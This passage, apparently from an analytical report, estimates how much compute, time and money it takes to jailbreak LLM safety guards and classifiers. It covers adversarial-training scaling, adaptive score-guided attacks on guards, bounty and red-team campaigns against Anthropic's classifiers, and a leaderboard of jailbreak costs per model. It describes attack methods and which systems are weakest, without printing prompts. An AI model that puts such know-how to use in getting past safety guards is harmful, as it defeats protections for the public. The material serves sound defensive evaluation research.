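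Their forecast for much larger models is more favourable to developers. At a given level of training compute, a larger classifier generally takes more compute to attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that quadrupling the training compute of a small classifier doubles the compute needed to attack it, while using the same amount to train a larger classifier raises the attack compute to eight times its original level. If a developer keeps moving to larger models, attack compute would then grow faster than training compute, even though the slope for each model is below 1. Howe and colleagues conclude that, if the trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large adversarially trained model could eventually take more compute than defending it.

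This forecast leaves out the cost of running the classifier, which also grows with its size. A developer who relied on a larger classifier for protection would miss out on much of the savings Anthropic got from smaller classifiers and probes.

The classifiers' tasks in the experiment were also easier than a guard's or less relevant. The closest task was comparing the harmfulness of two conversations, and no model reached 75% accuracy on it even without an attack. The attack success rate gave equal weight to errors in both directions, such as mistaking an honest email for spam and mistaking spam for an honest email, and the researchers did not hold the false positive rate fixed. The main attack also needs the classifier's weights, so the slope below 1 is most relevant to open guards that anyone can download. It provides little evidence about an attacker who can only send messages to a chatbot.

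### Where the gains run out for images

Image recognition experiments cover a much wider range of compute. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy under attack in 2017. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reached 73.71% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). Training their best network took more than $10^{21}$ operations and several hundred million artificial images.

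To predict what further spending would achieve, they trained networks of eight sizes on different amounts of data and fitted formulas to the results. For training images of perfect quality, the formula is

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

where $L$ is a loss that combines performance on altered and unaltered images, $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow. The constant $E$ remains however much the developer spends.

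The fitted curve levels off near 90% accuracy under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which is also about 90%, would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 modern GPUs. Going from $10^{21}$ to $10^{30}$ operations takes about 30 doublings and would add about 17 percentage points, or a little over half a point per doubling on average, with smaller gains towards the end. An extrapolation over a factor of a billion could easily be wrong, but the error would have to be very large for reaching human performance to be practical.

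Developers can still make progress by using the same compute more efficiently. Bartoldson and colleagues used as much training compute as the previous record holder, but trained a network less than a third as large and got about one percentage point more accuracy. Better artificial images would also help. Their formulas predict that, at $10^{25}$ operations, perfect artificial images would reduce the loss about as much as unlimited extra compute.

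Part of the plateau comes from invalid test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 examined the 2,629 of 10,000 altered images that had fooled the best network. Based on their answers, the team classed 727 as invalid because the change had made the object unrecognisable or had produced a convincing picture of something else. Without these images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49%, and estimated human accuracy rises from about 90% to about 96%.

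There is no reason to expect a text guard to level off at the same figure, though the mislabelled rewrites described earlier could similarly limit its robustness. Cunningham and colleagues found that additional synthetic examples did not improve their probe. This also looks like a plateau, although a linear probe may just be too simple to benefit from more data.

### Nine rounds of training a Go program

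In the board game Go, the rules determine who has won, so wrong labels cannot explain a failure. The best Go programs are far stronger than any human player. Yet Tony Wang and others trained an adversary, a program that learns to exploit another program's mistakes, and it beat KataGo, the leading open program, in 97% of games. The adversary loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by using a ring-shaped group of stones to set a trap that people can easily learn to avoid.

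Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to remove the weakness with nine rounds of adversarial training. In each round, they trained KataGo against the adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. Each time, KataGo quickly learned to beat the latest adversary more than 95% of the time, provided it could search ahead before each move.

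With further training, the adversary could still beat the final version of KataGo. One adversary won 90% of its games after using 26% as much compute as the defence, and still won 42% when KataGo took 65,536 search steps before each move. Another, which had never played the intermediate versions of KataGo, used less than 5% of the defence's compute. It won 81% of games when KataGo took 512 search steps, but only 4% when KataGo took 4,096.

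How much the training raised the compute needed for an attack therefore depends on how long KataGo searches. At 256 steps, the second adversary was winning more than 60% of games after 500 GPU-days of training. The original adversary had needed longer to beat a KataGo with no adversarial training, so at this setting the nine rounds had apparently not increased the compute needed for a new attack. At 4,096 steps, the second adversary stopped improving, whereas the original one had soon learned to win even against long searches. The training had made KataGo harder to beat at that setting, at least for this adversary.

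Most of the reliably successful attacks used variants of the same trap. KataGo trained on many of these variants and still lost to versions with a slightly different arrangement of stones, a difference that hardly matters to a human player. The simple coverage model described earlier assumes that one example of a type is enough to block the whole type, an assumption that was much too optimistic for KataGo, at least.

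The compute figures point to the same bottleneck. Blocking any one known attack took little compute, but training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training KataGo against them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program might become fully robust if researchers could find attacks with less compute and train the program on a large enough collection of them.

Go should be a favourable case for the defence. A player has only a few hundred possible moves each turn, and a program can avoid the trap without playing worse on ordinary positions, whereas a guard has to handle any text and still let harmless requests through. But the adversaries trained with unlimited access to the outputs of KataGo's network, a large advantage that an operator can deny to chatbot users.

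### What one attack budget hides

The Go results change with the amount of search, and results for language models also change with the attacker's budget. Researchers often report attack success at only one budget, such as ten attempts. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) instead plotted success against the compute an attacker used. They based this on the work factor, a computer security measure of the effort needed to break a system. They tested ten chat models without separate guards.

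The table gives their results for two versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 billion and 7 billion weights. The cost is the average compute per request, in trillions of operations, by the time half the requests have succeeded.

| Attack | Success in ten attempts, small model | Cost, small model | Success in ten attempts, large model | Cost, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search guided by the model's gradients | 99% | 20.0 | 73% | 399.7 |
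| Rewording by another LLM | 99% | 15.5 | 97% | 38.9 |
| Ready-made templates | 99% | 8.2 | 94% | 22.8 |

All three attacks on the small model had the same success rate, but the one that used the most compute needed more than twice as much as the one that used the least. On another model, which had no safety training, every attack succeeded on every request, and the compute they used differed by a factor of 6.4.

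The gradient search takes 20 times as much compute on the large model as on the small one. Most of that increase comes from the model's size rather than from resistance to attack. The large model has about 15 times as many weights, so each attempt takes about 15 times as much compute, while the attacker needs only about a third more attempts. The attacker can also switch to templates, so the increase they would face is in the compute needed for the least demanding of the three attacks. That is 2.8 times as high on the large model as on the small one.

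The ranking of two models can also depend on how much compute the attacker has. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a Qwen3 model with a version that had extra safety training on adversarial prompts in ordinary language. Against rewording attacks, the original model was more robust when the attacker had little compute, and the safety-trained version was more robust when the attacker had more. Testing only with little compute would have suggested that the extra training reduced robustness.

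Safety training made the model more vulnerable to the gradient search, raising the success rate after ten attempts from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the natural-language prompts used in training and the strings the search produces. The cost of an attack on the safety-trained model varied about fivefold by subject, with harassment among the best protected and cybercrime among the worst.

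The published compute totals seem to leave out the judge, an 8-billion-weight LLM that read about 2,000 tokens at a time. By the paper's formula, each reading takes around 30 trillion operations, which is more than the entire total of 8.2 trillion in the table. Leaving the judge out may be fair, since a real attacker can simply read the answers, but it affects the comparison between attacks. The three attacks also did not adapt to any defence.

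Even the most expensive attack in this study costs very little. A run of the gradient search on 200 requests took 3 to 10 GPU-hours. At the $2 an hour assumed earlier, that is 3 to 10 cents per request, and a twentyfold increase would bring it to $2 at most. For attacks like these, the attacker's skill, time and risk of losing an account probably matter far more than the price of compute.

### What doubling the training compute costs an attacker

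The curves of Howe and colleagues come closest to answering this for text classifiers. Let $T$ be the compute spent on adversarial training and $C$ the attack compute needed for a 2% success rate. A straight line with slope $s$ on their logarithmic plot corresponds to

$$C=k\,T^{s}$$

where $k$ is a constant. Doubling $T$ multiplies $C$ by $2^{s}$. Howe and colleagues show the lines in plots without giving the values of $s$, but they report that it is below 1 for every model size. Doubling the training compute therefore raises the attacker's cost by a factor of less than 2, and their published figures do not allow a more exact answer.

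It matters a great deal how far below 1 the slope is. The slopes in this table are hypothetical.

| Slope $s$ | Effect on the attacker's cost when training compute doubles | Training compute needed to double the attacker's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.87 times as high | 2.2 times as much |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as high | 4 times as much |
| 0.2 | 1.15 times as high | 32 times as much |

The other experiments do not provide the missing number. Ziegler and colleagues timed attacks on four versions of a classifier but did not systematically vary the developer's compute. Bartoldson and colleagues varied it over a wide range but measured accuracy against attacks of a fixed strength, so their curves do not show what resources an attacker would need.

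A low slope may still be acceptable to a company that can spend far more than its attackers. With a slope of 0.5, increasing training compute 10,000-fold makes each attack 100 times as expensive. The company pays for the training once, while every attacker faces the higher cost. This advantage disappears if one attacker publishes a universal jailbreak.

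## Tests on unseen attacks and on attackers who adapt

Howe and colleagues found that adversarial training helped less when the test attacks differed from the training attacks. The result of any robustness test depends on how different its attacks are from those the guard has trained on, and evaluators can increase that difference in steps. In the table, a family is a group of attacks that share a technique.

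| Attacks in the test | What is new to the guard | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks from the training data | nothing | the guard has learned its examples |
| New examples of known families | the wording | the guard recognises the technique, or just the style of the dataset |
| New families | the wording and the technique | the guard has learned something that different techniques have in common |
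| Attacks optimised against this guard | whatever the attacker finds | this attacker found no gap within this budget |

All but the last are static tests. A guard can do almost perfectly on all of them and still fail as soon as someone searches for its weak points.

### Why guards do worse on new prompts

Young tested ten public guards on 1,445 prompts. All ten did worse on the 145 prompts written for the study than on the public ones, and the accuracy of the best guard, Qwen3Guard-8B, fell from 91.0% to 33.8%. Young suspects contamination (public prompts in the training data) but acknowledges that the study can't prove it.

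Some of the reported drops come from the different shares of harmful prompts in the two sets, about 62% in the public set and 93% in the new one. A guard that allows nearly everything will therefore score much better on the public set. LlamaGuard-3-8B classified 97.3% of all harmless prompts correctly, but only 21.8% of harmful ones. With those rates in both sets, its accuracy would have been about 51% on the public prompts and 27% on the new ones. Its actual scores were 51.1% and 24.8%, so the mix of prompts explains nearly all of its drop.

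The mix explains only about 3 of the 57 percentage points that Qwen3Guard lost. Young's totals imply that the classifier caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts but at most 36% of the harmful new ones.

Contamination would explain why the guards with the best public scores fell furthest, but so would the difficulty of the new prompts. If those prompts are hard for every guard, the scores that started highest have the most room to drop. Consistent with this, all nine guards in Young's comparison scored between 24% and 51% on the new prompts.

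Some of the new prompts may also have debatable labels. One of Young's examples asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information). A company's security trainer could ask the same question, so a guard that allows it may be right. Young reports strong agreement between the labellers, but they could have agreed on labels that were too strict. The guards did worst on 28 prompts with a business setting, where 96.8% of their verdicts were wrong.

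A researcher could separate these explanations by writing new prompts as blunt as the public ones. A guard that had memorised the public prompts would do badly on the new ones, while a guard that is weak only on subtle requests would do well. Business Standard reported in November 2026 that Anthropic also recommends new and varied test data to reduce the risk of contamination.

#### Learning the dataset instead of the attack

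A guard can do badly on new data even if the new prompts are no harder than the old ones. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained linear probes on about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and measured their AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets. When Fomin left out one dataset at a time and tested on that, the AUC fell to 0.912, so the probe ranked 8.8% of pairs wrongly instead of 0.4%.

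Eleven of the datasets contain only malicious prompts or only harmless ones, so a probe can predict the label by identifying the source of the prompt. A separate classifier correctly identified the source of 96.6% of prompts. But this shortcut may not be the main cause of the drop. When Fomin removed 14 features that seemed to serve as shortcuts, the AUC barely changed, apparently because other features carried the same information. Datasets with both kinds of prompt also showed large drops. On one with equal numbers of each, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1%.

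Results on unfamiliar datasets were also unpredictable. Two probes both had an AUC above 0.99 in the ordinary test, but on one held-out dataset, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of the attacks while the probe on a small Qwen model caught none.

A guard's score can also drop because the new test covers a different task. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a detector from the company Protect AI had a perfect F1 score on a test that overlapped with public data, and a score of zero on an unseen collection of harmful and harmless requests. The paper attributes this to memorisation. However, the detector looks for prompt injection, which means instructions to an AI system hidden in a document or web page, and a plain harmful request contains none. Fomin also found that a Protect AI detector caught none of the plain harmful requests in his collection, so a mismatch between the detector and the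 test seems at least as likely as memorisation.

New families of attack are usually harder for classifiers to detect than new examples of old ones. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) left one type of jailbreak at a time out of training and found that the classifier was less likely to detect the omitted type the more that type differed from the others. The amount of training data also varied, since omitting a common type left fewer examples.

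### One guard before and after adversarial training

In *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, the independent researcher Utkarsh Kanwat ran the whole range of tests on one guard, Shieldstral-1.0-3B, an open model with 3 billion weights. Kanwat trained it against one broad class of attacks and held out some attack families, and some of the text used to build the attacks, for testing.

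The training teaches the guard to score a whole text at least as high as its most harmful part. If $g$ gives the original guard's score for any text, and a text $x$ has the parts $x_1,\dots,x_k$, the target score is

$$t(x)=\max\{\,g(x),\;g(x_1),\;\dots,\;g(x_k)\,\}$$

For example, if the original guard scores the whole text 0.02 but scores one part 0.99 on its own, the new guard learns to score the whole text 0.99. Training on 16,250 examples took about 17 minutes on one consumer GPU, which would cost less than a dollar at the $2 an hour assumed earlier.

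| Test | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| Families used in training | 87.9% | 1.0–1.8% |
| Families used in training, built from new text | 69.4% | 0.7–1.4% |
| New families | 85.1% | 1.2–2.0% |
| New families, built from new text | 75.0% | 0.8–1.6% |
| Fixed list of 684 attacks on each request | 50 of 50 requests | 4 of 50 requests |
| Search guided by the guard's scores, up to 300 tries | 50 of 50 requests | 47 of 50 requests |

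The percentages are averages over single attacks, and the ranges cover two training runs. In the last two rows, the attacker succeeds on a request if any of the attacks on it worked. All rows exclude harmful requests that the guard would have missed without an attack.

This is about as good a result as adversarial training gets on static tests. The guard blocked new families of attack almost as well as familiar ones, and it held up against a long list of attacks. If each of the 684 attacks had an independent 0.8% chance of success, at least one would have worked on almost every request. In fact, attacks worked on only 4 of the 50 requests, so the guard's remaining failures were concentrated on a few requests.

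The score-guided search undid most of this. The attacker knew how the defence worked and could read the guard's score after every attempt. With at most 300 attempts per request, the search succeeded on 94% of requests (95% confidence interval 84% to 98%). Another attack, which used the guard's weights, succeeded on all 20 requests Kanwat tried it on.

The scores may not account for the whole difference between 4 and 47, because the search guided by scores could also draw on 500 ordinary user prompts that the fixed list did not include. Every successful attack used one of those prompts. A fair test of the scores would give both searches the same text.

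Of the 47 successful attacks, 34 shared a feature that appeared in only 162 of the 10,000 attacked training examples and in none of the attacks used to calculate the percentages in the table. More training on that feature might have blocked those 34, but the attacker could then have searched for new attacks.

#### How the number of attempts changes the result

Kanwat also ran a simpler search that used none of the techniques the guard had trained against. On the first attempt, before the search had seen any scores, it succeeded on 28% of requests against the original guard and 6% against the trained one. After up to 300 attempts, it succeeded on 70% and 52%. The measured reduction in successful attacks was therefore nearly four-fifths with one attempt, but only about a quarter with up to 300.

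The static tests also did not reveal a difference between two versions of the defence. One version put special markers, which users cannot type, around the text under review. Attacks from new families built from new text succeeded against this version 0.9% of the time, about the same as without the markers. But the search guided by scores succeeded on 34 of 50 requests with the markers and 47 without them. Each version was trained only once, so this difference could partly be chance.

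#### What happened to false positives

The training hardly changed how often Shieldstral blocked ordinary harmless text. On 699 such texts, the false positive rate was 5.9% before training and 5.2–5.3% after. The earlier discussion of costs covered the one increase that exceeded the study's limits. The rate for harmless text that resembled the attacks rose only from 0.2% to 0.7%.

The same method increased wrongful blocks much more on two other guards. On Llama Guard 3 1B, it cut the success rate of attacks from new families from 82.0% to 2.5%, but the share of harmless, attack-like text that the guard blocked rose from 2.4% to 22.5%. On Qwen3Guard 0.6B, that share rose from 10.5% to 25.9%. Kanwat does not know why the results for these guards were so different.

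Ordinary adversarial training, which labels each example only as harmful or harmless, did just as well against the new families. It also raised the share of undisguised harmful texts that Shieldstral caught from 47% to about 84%, while the false positive rate rose from 5.9% to between 12.6% and 14.9%. But the newly trained guard caught only about 8% of a related group of harmful texts, all of which the original guard had caught. Testing only the attacks that the developer wanted to block would not have revealed this drop.

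Kanwat's study is a single-author preprint that tests one small open guard, Shieldstral, on short English texts, and its adaptive tests cover only 50 requests. Shieldstral missed more than half of the harmful texts in the main sample even without an attack, so these results may not carry over to a stronger guard. Kanwat added the score-guided search after seeing earlier results, but this is less suspicious than it would normally be because the added test counted against Kanwat's own defence.

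### The same pattern in earlier defences

Image-recognition researchers faced this problem before chatbots were common. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them relied on making the gradient of the loss useless to an attacker. Inputs that fooled these networks still existed, and the three researchers designed new attacks that broke six of the defences completely and one partly. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the other two defences, and the new attacks did not disprove its claims.

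After that, more developers tested their own defences with adaptive attacks, but often not very well. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr and three colleagues bypassed 13 further defences whose developers had tried to run such tests. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues repeated the exercise for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second* (USENIX Security 2026). They bypassed 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

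These results are a good reason to distrust even an adaptive test run by the people who built the defence. Developers who know why a defence should work tend to try the attacks it was designed to stop, while outsiders have more reason to try other attacks.

At least one defence has held up when attackers were given more attempts. *AttriGuard* (2026) describes a defence for AI agents that tries to trace what caused each action. Raising the limit from 200 to 500 attempts per test case helped attackers against earlier defences but not against AttriGuard. However, AttriGuard's developers ran this test themselves, on a sample of only 61 cases, and the 2020 study warns against relying on such results before outsiders have tried to break the defence.

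### What a successful adaptive attack proves

A successful adaptive attack proves that someone with the same access and budget can beat the guard, but it is much weaker evidence about how much effort that takes. In Kanwat's test, the search beat the original guard on 50 requests and the trained guard on 47, both within 300 attempts. If the search had typically needed 5 attempts against the original guard and 250 against the trained one, training would have multiplied the attempts needed by 50. If it had typically needed 20 against both, training would have achieved almost nothing. Both cases fit the same totals, so the comparison does not give the ratio $C_1/C_0$.

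#### Scores and unlimited attempts

The conditions in Kanwat's test are realistic for an open guard. An attacker can download Shieldstral, run it and read its score as often as necessary without anyone noticing. An operator who uses an open guard unchanged should therefore assume that attackers can practise on it. However, the search in the test could also use the exact instructions given to the guard, which real attackers might not have.

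Against a hosted chatbot, the search would have no scores to guide it, so its success rate could be far lower than 94%. If the operator also closed accounts after five blocked requests, as in the earlier example, 300 failed attempts would use up 60 accounts for a single harmful request. These limits make an attack harder but do not rule it out. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, has developed an automated attack that needs only black-box access.

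Some guards give different verdicts on the same input, so an attacker may also get through by luck. *Escalate or Close* (2026) tested models that sort web traffic into attacks and harmless requests, a job similar to a safety classifier's. A search guided by one model's scores got 43% of attacks from unfamiliar families past it within 300 queries. When the researchers submitted each successful attack five times, only 18% of the attacks got past the model most of the time. Luck may be enough for an attacker who needs to succeed once, but not for a novice who needs answers to a long series of questions.

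#### Getting past the guard and getting an answer

Many tests of guards, including Kanwat's, end when the guard allows the text, but in a real system the LLM can still refuse. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested WildGuard, a public guard, and counted its blocks separately from the LLM's refusals. They sent 100 harmful requests, disguised in two ways, to each of two LLMs. WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 of each hundred, and the LLM then refused another 34 to 44, or 47–63% of those that had got past the guard. Attackers obtained harmful answers to 25–48% of the full set.

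A system can therefore be safer than its guard. But a static test of the whole system may count the LLM's refusals as the guard's. Zhang and colleagues point out that some evaluation software can also overstate a guard's performance by giving it the undisguised request, which no guard would have in real use. Under those conditions, WildGuard blocked 98 of 100 requests and the attack success rate fell to 1%.

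Even if an attack gets past both the guard and the LLM, the disguise may make the answer worse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (*The Jailbreak Tax*, 2025) measured this by training models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, and then jailbreaking them. All the jailbreaks they tried on mathematics got past the refusals, but the accuracy of the answers fell by up to 92%.

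This protection weakens as models improve. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, mostly with multiple-choice questions about biology. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its performance when jailbroken. Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it could reason at length before answering. The jailbreak that most reliably evaded Anthropic's deployed classifiers reduced each protected model's performance by less than 5%.

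The loss was larger on questions that needed several steps of reasoning than on factual questions. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by an average of 40%. A jailbreak may therefore still make a model much less useful for a long project, but Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on that loss when they argue that a model is safe to release.

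## Red-teaming: hours, queries and money needed to break a system

Kanwat's tests recorded whether an attack succeeded within a set number of attempts, but not how much work a success took. Red-teaming can measure that work by counting the hours, queries or money people use to attack a complete system. Anthropic has published detailed results of this kind for several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers.

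### The first bounty programme

Sharma and colleagues gave the 183 active testers of their prototype ten forbidden questions about CBRN weapons and described the system's design to them. An LLM compared each answer with answers from a model without safeguards, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as high as those for relevant detail. For most of the programme, testers learned which of their answers had passed and could then submit once more. Payment rose with the number of questions answered.

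None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five. The best tester answered six across all of their reports.

A failed search still gives a lower limit on the average time needed to find a jailbreak. If an event has not happened in $n$ hours, its rate is at most about $3/n$ per hour, with 95% confidence. Testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours on a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, so similar testers would need at least about 1,600 hours on average to find one. This assumes a constant chance of success each hour, but real attackers learn as they go. The limit also applies to a prototype that was too restrictive to deploy, since it refused 44% of ordinary traffic.

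The results depended heavily on the choice of questions. Only four reports answered the hardest question, while more than 30 answered the easiest. Sharma and colleagues also concluded that the best reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading, and that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores suggested.

To estimate how much partial success helps an attacker, they modelled a weapons project as a series of steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, like the best tester, the chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. This calculation assumes the steps are independent, but a universal jailbreak works on nearly all of them, so the estimate is least reliable for the attacks that worry Anthropic most.

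### The public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic's public challenge used a version of the classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. Participants had more than 300,000 chats with it, and all four successes came in the last two days.

The prize money may have affected this timing. According to Anthropic's web post, the challenge had no cash prize for the first two of the five days without a success. On the third day, the company offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

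HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that one of the four winning entries used a universal jailbreak, one used a borderline case, and two used several separate jailbreaks. The distinction matters for the prize rules, but less for an attacker who can keep several jailbreaks and use whichever one works.

Participants in the challenge found one clearly universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours, while those in the earlier programme found none in 4,720. This does not show that the newer version was easier to break. If both versions had been equally hard to break, the hours spent on each would have given a 44% chance that the single discovery came in the challenge. Challenge participants also had fewer questions to answer and an automatic grader to guide them.

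### Results for the successors

Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced rewards of up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an updated system guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes an ongoing programme for systems already in use.

Cunningham and colleagues reported results from bounty campaigns against four designs. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. A universal jailbreak had to get answers to all eight.

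| Design | Guarded model | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Reported discovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 27 hours on average for four universal jailbreaks |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 100 hours for one universal jailbreak |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 33 hours on average for all five |
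| Probe, then probe and classifier together | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 30 hours |

The final design had the lowest rate of discoveries per query, a little over a quarter of the first design's. Discovery times did not follow a similar trend. The longest was 100 hours, for the exchange classifier, and the only discovery against the final design took less than a third of that time.

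Discovery times are also hard to compare because they include only the testers who succeeded. The person who broke the final design reported 30 hours of work, but the whole group spent an estimated 1,736 hours. An attacker of average ability and luck would therefore have to plan for far more than 30 hours.

A single discovery gives a very imprecise estimate of the average time needed to make one. Even if discoveries occurred independently and at a constant rate, one in 1,736 hours would be compatible with an average anywhere from about 310 to 69,000 hours. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier, the average cost would be between $31,000 and $6.9 million.

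Cunningham and colleagues also point out that the final design had the longest minimum discovery time of the four. That is to be expected even if the guards were equally hard to break, because the minimum of a small group tends to be higher than the minimum of a large one. If all discovery times came from the same distribution, a single time would have a 13 in 14 chance of exceeding the shortest of 13.

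### An exact test of the counts

The counts themselves might also differ by chance. To check, suppose that two designs are equally hard to break and that each query has the same small chance of revealing a vulnerability. Each discovery then belongs to the newer design with probability

$$p=\frac{Q_{\text{new}}}{Q_{\text{old}}+Q_{\text{new}}}$$

where $Q$ is the number of queries sent to each design. If testers made $n$ discoveries altogether, the chance that $k$ or fewer of them belong to the newer design is

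$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{n-j}$$

For the first and final designs, $p=198/893=0.222$ and $n=14$. The chance of no discoveries against the final design is 3.0%, and the chance of exactly one is 11.9%, for a total of 14.9%. A result at least this favourable to the final design would therefore occur about one time in seven even if nothing had improved.

| Newer design, compared with the first | Discoveries | Expected if equally hard to break | Chance of so few |
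|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 3.7 | 25% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 8.1 | 11% |
| Final design | 1 | 3.1 | 15% |
| All three newer designs together | 8 | 12.4 | 4.5% |

None of the three separate comparisons meets the usual 5% standard. The combined result for the newer designs just meets it, but only in a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that they were worse. A two-sided test gives 7%. Combining the results also treats three different systems as one.

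These results are too imprecise to show whether the designs were equally secure. The ratio of the first design's discovery rate to the final design's has a 95% confidence interval of 0.56 to 157, so the final design could be almost twice as easy to break as the first or more than a hundred times as hard. Even if testers had found nothing against the final design, that result would have had a 3.8% chance of occurring without any improvement.

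Researchers would need about 70 discoveries in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the discovery rate with a two-sided test. At the first design's rate, that would take roughly 2.4 million queries to each of two systems, while all four campaigns together used 1.7 million.

### Why queries are not independent trials

The exact test assumes that queries are independent and equally likely to succeed. But testers use many queries to develop one idea. Most of those queries fail for related reasons, and once the idea works, slight variations of it may work too. A few testers are also much better than the rest. The number of separate ideas, or of skilled testers, is therefore a better measure of sample size than the number of queries.

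If the 13 vulnerabilities in the first design came from only six separate ideas, the comparison would be six discoveries against one instead of 13 against one, and the chance of a result this favourable would rise from 15% to 52%. Six is a hypothetical number, but any such grouping makes the evidence weaker than the exact test indicates.

The number of queries per discovery also depends on how freely testers can send them. Participants in the early campaigns used API credits (prepaid access to the model), while those in the last two had access that used no credits. People who don't have to ration their queries may try more minor variations, which raises the number of queries per discovery even if the guard is no harder to break. Testers averaged about 114 queries an hour on the final design.

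Changes other than the new rewards probably made the later campaigns more productive. Cunningham and colleagues also gave testers practice questions with the marking criteria and replaced four of the eight target questions. In the first bounty programme, some questions had been more than seven times as easy to answer as others, so replacing half of them could have substantially raised or lowered the discovery rate.

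### Experts who did not take part in the bounty

Red-teaming results can depend heavily on who does the testing. Bounty participants sent the cascade 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak, but Cunningham and colleagues note that expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks of the same system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

A bounty can therefore miss an attack that a well-resourced group could find. Low pay may be one reason. Even if the successful tester of the final design had received the maximum reward of $35,000, that would average only about $20 per hour across all the testers' time. Skilled people with better-paid work have little reason to spend time on such an uncertain reward, but a government or criminal group could pay them a salary.

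Testers of the final design also found no universal jailbreak, but they sent only about a third as many queries as the cascade's testers. If bounty participants missed universal jailbreaks of the cascade after hundreds of thousands of queries, the same kind of test cannot rule them out for the final design.

### Expert time and automated attacks

Expert testers at the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in every system they examined, but the time they needed rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two systems released six months apart. This is the clearest published evidence that expert attack time can rise steeply. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the change as an improvement between model generations, but the comparison covers only two systems and is not an industry average.

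*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that, in the institute's work, biological misuse took 5 hours to unlock, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. General capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance. Davies credits the improvement in resistance to engineering investment rather than to the models becoming more intelligent.

A system that takes 7 hours to break for one kind of request may take minutes for another. This difference suggests that developers have strengthened protection mainly where they expect the most serious harm.

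In 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute reported that an automated attack, which had taken months to develop, succeeded against two leading companies' classifiers for a few hundred dollars in queries.

An attacker who develops a reusable tool pays far more for the first use than for later ones. Suppose development takes 500 hours at $100 an hour, and each use needs $300 of queries. The first use costs $50,300, but the average over 100 uses is $800. Anyone estimating the cost of an attack should therefore state whether the attacker has to develop the tool or can obtain it from someone else.

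### What FAR.AI's prices measure

In *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), FAR.AI tried to put the costs of attacking different companies' models on a common scale. It tested four leading models in July 2026: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

The tests used 1,000 attacks generated by randomly combining known techniques and another 500 designed by an experienced tester. They covered five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one subject.

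| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-designed attacks | Average cost per jailbreak found by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

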